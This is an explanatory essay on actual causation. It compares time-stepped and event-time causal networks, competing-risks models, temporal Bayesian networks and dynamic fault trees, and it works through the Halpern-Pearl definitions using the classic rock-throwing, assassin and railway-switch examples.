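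A network with time steps is also incomplete until we know how long a step lasts. In another of their examples, an eight-hour task is due by Friday. If each step is a minute, the variable for progress on the task needs 480 values. If each step is a second, it needs 28,800, and reaching Friday takes sixty times as many steps. The two models describe the same process, but we can compare them only after matching each step of the first with sixty of the second.

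Probabilities depend on the length of a step too. Suppose that Suzy and Billy each throw rocks at random, and that each has a 0.19 chance per second of hitting the bottle while it is whole. With steps of half a second, the chance per step must be 0.1, because 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The probability that the bottle survives a given time is the same in either network, but the probability of a tie isn't:

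| Length of a step | Chance per step for each child | Share of shatterings in which both hit in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.19 | 10.5% |
| ½ second | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| ¼ second | 0.051 | 2.6% |

If the rocks arrive at random moments, exact ties almost never happen. All the ties in the last column come from dividing time into steps, and halving the step roughly halves their number. In each tie, the network represents preemption as symmetric overdetermination. We could break the ties by adding an arrow from Suzy's hit to Billy's within each step, but this would again assume that she always hits first.

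Shorter steps can therefore change which events count as causes. If Billy's rock arrives a third of a second after Suzy's, both arrivals may fall in the same one-second step, so that both throws count as causes. With quarter-second steps, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Halpern shows that, in principle, adding variables can make an event alternate between cause and non-cause infinitely often, even if every added variable preserves the relations among the old ones. Halpern also proves that if we take into account which situations are normal, an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause but can't turn it back. Billy's throw changes from cause to non-cause, which this result allows.

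If the gap between the arrivals can be arbitrarily small, no time step is short enough for every case. One might therefore want a network with a node for every instant. But time is dense in most physical theories, meaning that there is always another moment between any two. *The Limits of Causal Graphs* (McHugh 2020) shows that arrows in such a network can't represent influence that travels through dense time.

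McHugh's example is a torch that lights up a row of points. Whether a point is lit depends on whether points nearer the torch were lit a moment earlier. Between any of those nearer points and the point itself there is always another, and once we fix whether that one is lit, the one farther away makes no difference. McHugh calls dependence dense at a variable Y if, for any parents X of Y, there are other parents Z such that changing X never changes Y once Z is fixed. McHugh proves that Y then can't depend on any of its parents.

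Suppose that changing X changes Y while Y's other parents keep their values. Z is one of those parents, so it stays fixed. But changing X can't change Y when Z is fixed, which contradicts the assumption. An arrow has to represent the last step before the effect, and dense time has no such step.

McHugh's alternative replaces arrows with a set of possible histories, such as all those in which light travels at its usual speed. To intervene at a given time, we keep the past as it was, change the state at that moment, and follow every possible history that continues from the new state.

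The theorem matters little in practice for two rocks. If we know that they arrive a tenth of a second apart, steps of a twentieth of a second will put the arrivals in the right order. Engineers and scientists routinely approximate continuous processes with small steps, and *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains* likewise treats discrete structural equations as approximations of differential equations. Halpern and Peters have extended structural equations to continuous variables, but *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) objects that it isn't clear how to express the order of events or temporary changes in their framework. A simpler way to keep time continuous is to give each event one node whose value is the time when it happens.

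## Times as values: races between causes

Suppose Billy throws at time 0 and his rock needs 0.9 seconds to reach the bottle. Suzy throws 0.3 seconds later, but her rock needs only 0.5 seconds. Hers arrives at 0.8 seconds and his at 0.9, so hers breaks the bottle even though he threw first. The time between a cause and the moment when it would produce its effect is the cause's latency. If a node's value is the time at which an event happens, with "never" as an extra value, three equations cover the story:

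- AS = TS + LS
- AB = TB + LB
- TE = min(AS, AB)

TS and TB are the times of the throws, and LS and LB are the latencies. AS and AB are the times when the rocks reach the place where the bottle stands, and TE is the time when the bottle shatters. "Never" counts as later than any other time. The rock that arrives first breaks the bottle, and if both arrive at the same time, the result is a tie.

This is an ordinary network without cycles, and interventions work as usual. Catching Suzy's rock sets AS to "never", so TE becomes 0.9. Delaying her throw means setting TS to a later time. If the latencies are uncertain, they have probability tables of their own. If they are also independent of each other, the table for TE follows from

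P(TE > t | TS = s, TB = b) = P(LS > t − s) × P(LB > t − b)

because the bottle is still whole at time t only if neither rock has arrived.

The same equations cover every order, so the modeller doesn't need to know who was first. The network has no arrow between the rocks, because Billy's rock arrives at 0.9 seconds whether or not the bottle is still there. This avoids Ross and Woodward's complaint about nodes that can't take every combination of values. McHugh's theorem about dense time isn't an obstacle, because the arrows run from the time of one event to the time of another and don't have to pass through every instant between them. If we record only whether each time is "never", we get the coarse network again.

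### A race with a head start

Rocks take much the same time on every flight, but many causes take a less predictable time to act. Someone exposed to a virus may fall ill tomorrow, next week or never. The simplest random latency has a constant rate. If the rate is 1 per unit of time, a cause that has started but not yet acted has about a 0.01 chance of acting in the next hundredth of a unit, however long it has been running. The probability that it still hasn't acted t units after it started is e^(−t), which is about 0.368 after one unit.

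Suppose that causes A and B both act at a constant rate of 1, and that A starts at time 0 and B at time 1. The probability that A acts before B starts is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632. If A has not acted by time 1, each cause is equally likely to act first, because a constant rate does not depend on how long a cause has been running. The probability that A acts first is therefore 0.632 + 0.368 / 2 = 0.816. With a head start of two units, it would be 0.932.

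The probability that A caused the effect changes from 0.816 once we learn when the effect happened. An effect before time 1 must have come from A, and a later one has an even chance of having come from A. The 0.816 is the average of these two probabilities, 1 and 0.5, weighted by how often the effect happens in each period.

The same reasoning works for rates that differ or change over time. Let hA(t) be A's rate at time t, meaning its chance per unit of time of acting at t if it hasn't acted before, and define hB(t) in the same way. For A to produce the effect just after t, neither cause can have acted by t, and A must then act. The probability of this is the chance that neither has acted, times hA(t), times the length of the short interval. For B we replace hA(t) with hB(t). The other factors are the same and cancel, so if the effect happened at time t,

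Probability that A produced it = hA(t) / (hA(t) + hB(t))

The probability that a given cause produced the effect is its share of the total rate when the effect occurs, and this rule works for any number of causes. If B has a rate of 9 instead of 1, A still acts first 67% of the time because of its head start, but an effect after time 1 came from B with probability 0.9. If instead each cause's rate is twice the time since it started, A's share gradually shrinks. At time 1.5 the rates are 3 and 1, and at time 2 they are 4 and 2, so A's share falls from 3/4 to 2/3. Some psychological models of how people judge which cause acted use similar calculations with latencies.

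These answers depend on the assumption that neither cause affects the other's latency. Suppose we know only when A and B started and when the effect happened. Effects before time 1 must have come from A, so A's share of all the effects is at least 0.632. The data would look the same if B, on starting, blocked A and then acted at a rate of 2, which would make A's share 0.632. They would also look the same if A blocked B and doubled its own rate as soon as B started, which would make A's share 1. So recording times narrows the possible range from 0–1 to 0.632–1, and assuming independence then gives 0.816. By contrast, the coarse network left the answer open even when we assumed that the children's aims were independent.

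### Knowing the winner but not the loser's time

Statisticians who study survival call this situation competing risks. Suppose an animal may die of heart disease or of an infection. Each risk has a hidden time, the age at which the animal would die if that risk were the only one. We observe only the earlier of the two times and which risk caused the death.

These records include the cause of each death, which the coarse network leaves out. We can also get the rates from them by counting how many of the animals still alive at a given age die of each cause soon afterwards. The rule about shares of the total rate then holds without assuming that the hidden times are independent.

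But we can't tell from the records how long an animal that died of an infection would have lived without it. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that infinitely many joint distributions of the hidden times fit any given set of records. Suppose that animals die at a total rate of 2, half of them from each cause. The records would be identical in each of the following three cases. The hidden times may be independent, so that curing the infection would give an infected animal one more unit of time on average. The animals that die of an infection may be so frail that heart disease would have killed them a day later. Or they may have such strong hearts that heart disease would never have killed them.

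Tsiatis also proved that one of the joint distributions that fit always makes the hidden times independent. Somebody who assumes independence, fits the model and finds that it matches the data perfectly has therefore learned nothing about whether the assumption is true. In one of the paper's examples, the probability that the hidden times exceed t1 and t2 is

exp(−0.1 × t1 − 0.2 × t2 − 0.02 × t1 × t2)

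The last term makes the two times dependent. If the first risk were the only one, 37% of animals would live past age 10. A statistician who had perfect records but assumed independence would calculate 14%. Tsiatis concludes that a realistic treatment of the problem needs to consider the biology, such as whether people with heart disease are more likely to die of pneumonia.

With enough trials of throwing, we can learn from the coarse network how often the bottle would break without Suzy's throw, but not whose rock broke it. Death records have the opposite limitation, since even a large number of them would show only what killed each animal, not whether it would have died soon anyway.

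We can still put limits on the answer. In the race between A and B, A has produced the effect by time 2 in 79% of cases and B in 16%. If B had been absent, A would have produced the effect by then in between 79% and 95% of cases, since it might or might not have done so in the 16% where B produced it first. If the latencies are independent, the figure is 86%. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, discuss the same problem for a machine with two ways of failing. They credit Peterson with the best possible bounds at each single time, and Crowder with noticing that these are not the best possible for the whole curve.

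*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which we can also recover the hidden times by measuring something about each individual that affects the risks, such as a dose. Roughly, if some individuals have a negligible risk from one cause, they show how the other behaves almost alone. The result covers two standard families of models, in which the measured factors either multiply the rates or stretch and shrink the times.

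### Four ways to build a model of order

Engineers and computer scientists have built several kinds of models around these ideas:

| Kind of model | Value of a node | What the modeller supplies | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-node network | The interval in which a change happened, usually counted from a parent event, or "no change" | A probability for each interval and each combination of parents | Which fault explains these symptoms? |
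| Network of irreversible events | The instant of the event on a shared clock, or "never" | A probability for each delay | What caused this event, and what will happen when? |
| Continuous-time Bayesian network | The current state, which can change at any moment | A rate for each change, given the states of the parents | How long until this happens? |
| Dynamic fault tree | The time at which a part fails, or "never" | Failure rates and rules about order | How likely is the system to fail within a year? |

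*A Temporal Bayesian Network for Diagnosis and Prediction* (Arroyo-Figueroa and Sucar, 2013; first presented in 1999) illustrates temporal-node networks with a car accident. A head injury makes the driver's vital signs unstable within 10 minutes, heavy internal bleeding does so in 10 to 30 minutes, and slight bleeding in 30 to 60. The node for vital signs has one value for each of these intervals and one for "normal". The time at which the vital signs become unstable is therefore evidence about the injury. A dynamic Bayesian network for the same accident would need a copy of its variables for every ten minutes.

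They also built a network for the steam generator of a power plant, where water flow can rise because a pump speeds up or a valve opens. The delay is 25 to 114 seconds for the pump and 114 to 248 seconds for the valve. The paper gives the pump's delay in minutes, but this looks like a slip, since the two intervals are meant to meet. They trained the network on 800 simulated cases and tested it on 200 more. It was right 80% of the time when working back from the final symptoms and 95% when working from the steps in between.

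The delays identify the cause when only one of the two changes is recent or when both happened at the same time, but otherwise they may not. Suppose the valve opens at 0 seconds, the pump speeds up at 100 and the flow rises at 150. The delay is 150 seconds from the valve and 50 seconds from the pump, each within its expected interval. To choose between the two causes, we have to know how likely each delay is within its interval, as in the race.

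Galán and Díez (2002), in *Networks of probabilistic events in discrete time*, raise another problem with temporal-node networks, which assign each interval to just one possible cause even though several causes sometimes produce an effect together. In their own networks, every event has a time on the same clock and can happen at most once, so representing a light that goes on and off twice requires four events.

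They combine causes with a version of the noisy-OR that includes time. Each cause has a hidden node for the instant at which it would produce the effect, and the effect happens at the earliest of these instants. In one of their tables, an effect happens at the same instant as its cause with probability 0.5, one instant later with probability 0.1, and never with probability 0.4. If two causes follow this table, one at instant 0 and the other at instant 1, the results are:

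| Instant of the effect | Only the earlier cause produces it | Only the later cause does | Both do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The probability that the effect never happens is 0.16. The last column is part of an ordinary probability table, and the columns before it show which causes were responsible. If the effect happened at instant 1, the probability that the later cause alone produced it is 2/3.

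This approach also needs far fewer probabilities. With two causes and ten instants, a general table needs 1,210. If only the delays matter, and not the time on the clock, it needs 481. The noisy-OR needs 20, one for each cause and delay. Galán and Díez also describe an earlier continuous-time proposal by Berzuini, in which the rates of the causes add up. Independent latencies have this property, since the total rate in the race is hA(t) + hB(t). *CT-NOR* presents another continuous-time model for events in computer networks, fits it to the event times, and works out how it relates to the noisy-OR when time is discrete.

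*Comparison of two types of event Bayesian networks* (Galán, Arroyo-Figueroa and colleagues, 2007) compares the two kinds of network on the steam generator. The networks of irreversible events did better in general, possibly because they divided time more finely. The paper still recommends dynamic Bayesian networks for monitoring, where we want to know the system's state at every moment rather than when something changed. But it notes that dynamic networks need extra nodes that act as a memory to represent irreversible processes such as spreading faults. The network in which the bottle mended itself had no such nodes.

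Continuous-time Bayesian networks also track states, but without dividing time into steps. *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2002) describes how to generate a history from such a network. Each variable has a rate at which it would leave its current state. We draw a random waiting time using the sum of these rates, then choose which variable changes, with a probability equal to its share of the sum. Each change is therefore the result of a race like the one between A and B. We then update the rates of the variables that the changed variable influences, and repeat.

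These networks can contain cycles. Suppose Suzy and Billy keep throwing rocks, and each hits the bottle at a rate of 1 per minute as long as it is whole. We can draw arrows in both directions between their hits, so that either hit reduces the other's rate to zero. In an ordinary network, this pair of arrows gave probabilities that added up to 1.81. Here each child hits first with probability 0.5. If we prevent Suzy from hitting, Billy's rate stays at 1, as it should. We still need separate nodes for the two hits, because with only one node for the bottle, we would know that it breaks at a rate of 2 per minute but not who broke it.

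Nodelman and colleagues assume that two variables never change at the same instant, so two hits can't happen at once. To represent symmetric overdetermination, we would have to use one variable with "both" as a possible value. The rates also don't depend on how long a variable has been in its current state, which is a poor description of a rock that takes half a second to arrive. We can get closer by dividing the flight into stages. With ten stages, each with a rate of 10 per unit of time, the flight takes one unit on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 1 for a single stage with the same average. *Expectation Maximization and Complex Duration Distributions for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks* (2012) covers learning networks from data when durations have more complicated distributions.

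Calculating exact answers is hard because the direct method needs a matrix with a row for every combination of states, which means more than a million rows for twenty yes-or-no variables. We can't shrink the matrix by looking only at current values, because if X influences Y and Y influences Z, Z is independent of X only given the whole history of Y. Nodelman and colleagues compare two versions of Y that spend the same fraction of time in each state, though one switches ten times faster. In the long run, Z is in its first state 71.5% of the time with the slow version and 74.2% with the fast one. They conclude that exact calculation is probably intractable and offer an approximate method.

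Reliability engineers use fault trees, diagrams that trace the failure of a system back to failures of its parts. The gates in an ordinary fault tree combine failures by "and" and "or", and ignore their order. Dynamic fault trees add gates for which the order matters. Suppose a machine has a main pump, a spare, and a switch that turns on the spare when the main pump fails. If the switch fails first, the spare never starts and the machine stops. If the main pump fails first, the spare is already running and the machine no longer needs the switch. A priority-AND gate represents this, because its output fails only if its inputs fail in a given order. In terms of event times:

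Time of the output = time the pump fails, if the switch failed earlier; otherwise never

If the pump and the switch have the same constant failure rate and each has a 10% chance of failing within a year, there is a 1% chance that both fail that year, but only a 0.5% chance that they fail in the dangerous order. An ordinary "and" gate would overstate the risk by a factor of two.

The output of a priority-OR gate fails only if one particular input fails before the other, whether or not the other ever fails. This is close to what we want to know about the bottle, but the inputs must be the arrival times, which include the latencies. If we used the throw times, Billy would win because he threw first. The gate also needs a rule for ties. Like the other gates, it is an event-time node with an ordinary table, so we could add it to any network of irreversible events.

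### Hastening and delaying

In the race between the rocks, only removing the winner changes the time of the effect. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle breaks at 0.9 seconds instead of 0.8, while removing Billy's leaves the time at 0.8. This suggests a test that doesn't refer to processes, in which a cause is whatever changes the time of the effect. Halpern and Pearl attribute a principle of this kind to the philosopher L. A. Paul.

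*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (Miao, 2023) uses a similar idea. One assassin shoots a victim, and a second will shoot a little later if the victim is still alive. Miao uses one node for an early death and another for a late one. The first assassin causes the early death, but we can't say that the first assassin caused the victim to be dead later, because the victim would have been dead by then anyway. Miao defends the distinction by pointing out that nobody would regard dying now and dying in a hundred years as the same event.

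*Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987) gives an example of why changing the time of an event isn't enough to cause it. Heavy rain falls in April, and there are electrical storms in May and June. The forest is too wet to burn in May, but lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May, and the June fire would not have happened. Bennett thought it unacceptable to conclude that the rain caused the forest fire.

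Halpern and Pearl reply that there are two effects to ask about, there being a fire and the fire's being in June. Their model has a node for the fire with three values: no fire, fire in May and fire in June. Setting the rain to 0 changes the value from June to May, so the rain is a cause of the fire's being in June. It isn't a cause of there being a fire, because there is a fire with or without the rain. The storms are a cause of both. Halpern and Pearl also suggest making the contrast explicit by saying that the rain caused a fire in June as opposed to May. To test such a claim, we check whether the value changes to the stated alternative, not just to anything other than a June fire.

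This seems right about the rain, but it doesn't give us a way to choose the cause in a race. Suppose April is dry and lightning starts the fire in May. Without that strike, the June lightning would have burned the forest anyway. Like the rain in Bennett's story, the May lightning changes the month of the fire but not whether there is one. Yet nearly everybody would say it caused the fire.

A cause can delay its effect. The chemotherapy patient Quentin's treatment was a cause of his death even though it postponed it. So the fact that the lightning made the fire earlier and the rain made it later doesn't show that only the lightning was a cause.

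The equation with the minimum separates these cases. In Bennett's story, a fire could occur in May or in June, and the rain changes the time of the May fire to "never". The June fire then attains the minimum, and the June lightning started the process that led to it. The rain only removed a competitor. Quentin's chemotherapy delayed a competitor, the cancer, but it also started the process that led to the pneumonia. So the test should be whether the candidate cause started the winning process, and a change in the time of the effect is only a sign of that.

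A cause doesn't always change when the effect happens. Suzy's throw, for example, didn't change when Joe went without his cocktail. Halpern and Pearl conclude from this case that hastening or delaying can't be the basic principle for identifying causes. We can still find the cause by comparing when the two processes reach the bottle, where they meet, and then following the consequences to Joe. This doesn't work if the effect happens at the same time whichever cause is responsible, as in alleged cases of trumping, because there is then no earlier arrival.

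## How a definition picks out the actual cause

Even in the refined network, the but-for test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause, so we need a better rule for identifying the cause from the nodes' values. Halpern and Pearl run the test while holding chosen variables fixed. They published an original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015) then replaced both with a simpler one, the modified definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

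### Holding Billy's miss fixed

Under the modified definition, an event or a combination of events is an actual cause of an effect, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- Occurrence: the candidate and the effect both happened.
- Dependence: there is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the candidate, the effect does not happen.
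- Minimality: no smaller part of the candidate meets the conditions of occurrence and dependence.

When no variables are held fixed, the dependence condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause. Minimality excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

When both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, ST, BT, SH and BS are 1 and BH is 0. If we set ST to 0 while holding BH at 0, Suzy's rock doesn't hit the bottle, and neither does Billy's, because we are holding his miss fixed. The bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

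If we set BT to 0, ST and SH both stay at 1 whether or not we hold them fixed, because Billy's throw influences neither. The bottle therefore shatters whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause. It isn't part of a larger cause either. Removing both throws prevents the shattering, but Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, so the pair is not minimal. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every actual cause in a model. For this network, it returns only Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

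If Billy's rock is faster, his throw is the cause and the other throw is not. If the rocks arrive together, both hit variables equal 1, and holding either at 1 keeps the bottle broken, so only the two throws together are a cause. The definition therefore distinguishes the three refined networks that reduce to the same coarse one.

Holding BH at 0 means imagining that an accurately thrown rock does not hit an intact bottle, which may look like a trick. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, defend the method by comparing it to measuring influence along one path. Suppose that gender affects a loan decision through both salary and the applicant's perceived reliability. To isolate the influence through salary, we change gender while holding perceived reliability at its actual value. Similarly, holding BH at 0 isolates the influence through Suzy's hit.

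The method requires a suitable variable to hold fixed, and the network of event times has no node for Billy's miss. In that network, Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle breaking at 0.8 seconds instead of 0.9, but only the two throws together are a cause of it breaking at all.

### The coarse network under two definitions

The original definition also lets us set other variables to values they didn't have. If Billy doesn't throw in the coarse network, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is his. Under the modified definition, we may hold BT only at its actual value, 1, and the bottle then shatters whether or not Suzy throws. The same holds with the roles reversed, so neither throw is a cause by itself, but the two together are.

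Because it allows this extra freedom, the original definition needs another condition to rule out Billy's throw as a cause in the refined network. We divide the variables into those on the route from the candidate to the effect and the rest, and we may set the rest as we like. The effect must then happen when the candidate keeps its actual value, even if we return any variables on the route to their actual values. Suppose we set ST to 0, so that the bottle shatters only if Billy throws. BH is on his route and was actually 0. If we return it to 0, the bottle survives although he throws, so his throw isn't a cause. Suzy's throw meets the condition when we set BT to 0, because SH was actually 1 and is enough to break the bottle.

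| Network | Causes under the original definition | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Each throw | Only the pair |
| Refined, Suzy's rock first | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| Refined, rocks together | Each throw | Only the pair |

Halpern suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause under the modified definition. He sees an advantage in the distinction. Under the modified definition, when a forest needs two matches to burn, each match is a cause by itself, but when either match is enough, only the pair is a cause. Under the original definition, each match is a cause in both forests. *Actual causality in fault trees*, a 2026 paper, notes that causes under the original definition are always single events.

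Halpern shows that adding a node to a model can change which events count as causes. In his example, lightning and a dropped match would each have burned a forest down. Suppose the model has an extra node that is 1 if there is a match and no lightning, and the fire occurs if there is lightning or if this node is 1. The lightning is then the only cause, and the match isn't even part of a cause. Halpern considers this a feature, because adding the node shows that we care whether the fire was due to the lightning.

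This defence is harder to accept for the rocks. A node for "only Billy throws" would make Suzy's throw the sole cause, and a node for "only Suzy throws" would make Billy's the sole cause, even if the rocks arrived together. Neither node adds any information beyond the two throws. BH is different because a film of the bottle can show that its equation is wrong.

### Which settings are allowed

Mark Hopkins and Judea Pearl found a case in which the original definition is too permissive. A prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl loads and shoots his own gun. Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob doesn't shoot. Carl loads and shoots his, and the prisoner dies. If we imagine that Bob shot and Carl didn't, the death depends on Ann's loading the gun. The original definition therefore counts her loading it as a cause of the death, even though nobody fired that gun.

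The updated definition excludes this by requiring the effect to happen even if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we remove Carl's shot and Bob still does nothing, the prisoner survives although Ann loaded the gun, so her act isn't a cause. The modified definition gives the same result more simply. We may hold Carl's shot and Bob's inaction fixed, and the prisoner then dies whatever Ann does.

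*Actual causality in fault trees* shows that, even under the original definition, adding a node to a model can have the same effect as the updated condition. Its model of a doorbell has a node that is 1 exactly when two other nodes are both 1. Removing this node makes one of the other two a cause of the failure, although the models with and without it are logically equivalent. In the prisoner's case, the corresponding node would record whether Bob fired a loaded gun.

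Even the updated definition allows too many hypothetical changes in elections. Suppose that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, either of the runner-up's two supporters could have forced a 9–9 tie by also switching to the third candidate. Under the original and updated definitions, the votes for the runner-up are therefore causes of the winner's victory, but they would not be causes if the third candidate hadn't been on the ballot. Under the modified definition, any eight of the winner's supporters together form a cause, and the runner-up's supporters are not part of any cause.

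But holding variables at their actual values can also give misleading results. In an example by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin poisons a victim's coffee only because a bodyguard has put an antidote in it, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the bodyguard's act is a cause of survival under all three definitions. Yet the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee if the bodyguard had not acted. Halpern acknowledges that none of the three definitions can deal with this case without further information.

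### Two stories with the same equations

The coarse network fails because it lacks a variable. A different problem arises when two stories have the same equations and the same values, but people make different causal judgements about them. In a simpler story about the bodyguard, the assassin has a change of heart and doesn't use the poison. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim drinks it and survives. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this with the forest fire:

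| Variable | Forest | Coffee | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Lightning strikes | The assassin doesn't use the poison | 1 |
| Y | Somebody drops a match | The bodyguard adds the antidote | 1 |
| Z | The forest burns | The victim survives | 1 |

In both stories, Z = max(X, Y). The forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. It seems reasonable to call the match a cause of the fire, but most people wouldn't say that the antidote caused the victim to survive. A rule that uses only the equations and values must classify the match and the antidote the same way. Both are causes under the original definition, and each is part of a cause under the modified one. Halpern finds the modified definition's result not so unreasonable for the antidote, since the victim would have died if there had been poison and no antidote.

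Adding a variable can sometimes distinguish such stories, as with the rocks. Let N be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison and 0 otherwise, and let the victim survive if there is no poison or if N is 1. N was actually 0, because there was no poison to neutralise. If we hold N at 0 and add poison, the victim dies, so the assassin's restraint is a cause by itself and the antidote no longer counts as one. This model has the same structure as the one in which lightning is the only cause of the fire, and the antidote has the same role as Billy's throw.

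Hall, Hitchcock and Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed instead to add information about what is normal. In Halpern and Hitchcock's version, each complete course of events has a rank, which is 0 if it is perfectly normal and higher the stranger it is. When we test for dependence, we may consider only courses of events that rank no higher than the actual one. A forest with neither lightning nor a match is more normal than one with both, so we may consider it, and the match counts as a cause.

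For the coffee, they suggest rank 0 if nobody adds anything, 1 if the coffee contains only poison or only antidote, and 2 if it contains both. They conclude that the antidote is no longer a cause, but with these ranks it still is. The actual case, antidote without poison, has rank 1. Poison without antidote, the case in which the victim dies, also has rank 1, so we may consider it. To get the intended verdict, we have to rank poison as stranger than antidote or, as Halpern later suggested, treat these two cases as incomparable.

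Suppose Billy is ill in a hospital and one of its 100 doctors is assigned to treat him, but nobody does, and he is still ill the next day. Any of the 100 could have cured him, yet we blame only the assigned doctor. We can rank the possibilities from most to least normal. Treatment by the assigned doctor has rank 1, no treatment has rank 2, and treatment by an unassigned doctor has rank 3. We may therefore consider treatment by the assigned doctor, which is more normal than what happened, but not treatment by the other 99, which is less normal.

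Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeller can make any causal claim false by giving the actual course of events a low enough rank. They hope to limit this by requiring modellers to justify their ranks with statistics, laws, moral rules or the proper function of a device. These are legitimate grounds in a courtroom, but they don't help with the two rocks, because it is no more normal for Suzy's rock to arrive first than for Billy's.

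### Adding a timing or a physical connection

Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (2018), object to holding BH at 0 because this ignores why Billy's rock didn't hit, which is that it came too late. They replace the hits with arrivals. SA is 1 if Suzy's rock arrives where the bottle stands, and BA is 1 if Billy's does:

- SA = ST
- BA = BT
- BS = max(SA, BA)

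These equations are the same whoever was first. The order comes from a timing, a separate list that gives the time of each event.

The definition lies between two limits. If the effect depends on an event by the but-for test, that event is a cause, and every cause must contribute to the effect. An event contributes directly if it belongs to a set of actual events that guarantees the effect but would not guarantee it without that event. It contributes indirectly if a chain of direct contributions leads from it to the effect. Both throws contribute in the arrival network because either arrival guarantees the shattering.

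Timing distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Production is, roughly, contribution in which no event comes later than what it helps to bring about. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but Billy's didn't, because the bottle shattered before his rock arrived. This agrees with common sense and doesn't require imagining that a rock missed, but it does require knowing the order of arrival, which the network of event times already contains.

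For Beckers and Vennekens, production alone isn't enough. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) calls the remaining condition asymmetry, meaning that the absence of the cause would not also have produced the effect. Suzy's throw meets this condition in the arrival network, because if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle and her not throwing would have contributed nothing. But if Billy throws only when Suzy doesn't, her not throwing would have made him throw, and so would also have produced the shattering. By this definition, her throw is not a cause in early preemption, which explains why the encyclopedia lists Beckers and Vennekens as dissenters.

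In 2008, the philosopher Toby Handfield and colleagues proposed using physical connections. In their account, every arrow must correspond to a possible physical process, and if events on one path make a process on another path impossible, we remove that process's arrow. Suzy's hit makes it impossible for Billy's rock to break the bottle, so we delete Billy's arrow to the bottle, and the but-for test then correctly picks out Suzy's throw. As with the timing, we must first know which process blocked the other.

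### Definitions that use only the equations

Other researchers want to get as far as possible without timings or norms. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Combining different ways of making "sufficient" and "necessary" precise gives twelve definitions. Beckers proves that one of them is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition but recommends another. Roughly, the recommended definition counts an event as a cause if it and other actual events together guarantee the effect through a network of intermediate steps, and some alternative to the event would not guarantee the effect through any part of that network.

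Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees the shattering, whatever Billy does. If she doesn't throw, neither step guarantees that the bottle breaks, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't guarantee the shattering through his hit, because his hit didn't happen. In the coarse network, each throw guarantees the shattering directly, so both are causes, as they are under Halpern and Pearl's original definition.

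In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) takes a different approach and proposes that claims about actual causes help us learn and communicate a causal model. We may not be sure of every arrow, so we should also consider simpler models that lack some of them. Removing an arrow leaves the effect partly undetermined. For example, without the arrow from BH to BS, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise it may or may not shatter.

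An event is a cause if the effect might not have happened without it in the original model or in some permitted simplification. In the simplified model, the bottle might have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause. The other permitted simplifications disconnect Billy's throw from the bottle, so his throw is not a cause. Beckers presents this as vindicating the but-for idea, but grants that it takes a very broad view of what is possible.

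The new definition also corrects a flaw in Beckers's 2021 definition. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. Here too, adding an apparently harmless node, for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, makes her not throwing a cause of the shattering under the older definition.

### The assassin's backup and the railway switch

The recent dispute is about whether equations can distinguish early preemption from a switch. In Hitchcock's example of early preemption, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. In Hall's example of a switch, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks meet again before the station. Most people say that the trainee caused the death, and most philosophers say that the engineer didn't cause the train to arrive. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without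 Making a Difference*, gives the usual equations for the assassins:

- D = C
- B = min(A, 1 − C)
- E = max(D, B)

C is 1 if the trainee shoots, and A is 1 if the supervisor is ready to shoot. D and B are the two processes that could lead to the death, E. In the train example, C is the engineer's act, D and B are the right-hand and left-hand tracks, E is the arrival, and B is 1 − C.

Under the modified definition, C is a cause in both examples, because E becomes 0 when we hold B at 0 and set C to 0. For the train, this means imagining that the engineer sends it left and it goes down neither track. Halpern excludes this possibility as less normal than what actually happened. But the same reasoning could also rule out Suzy's throw as a cause, because it is hardly more normal for a sure shot like Billy to miss an intact bottle than for a train to take neither track. The original definition avoids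 this problem for the rocks, since it lets us imagine that Billy never threw.

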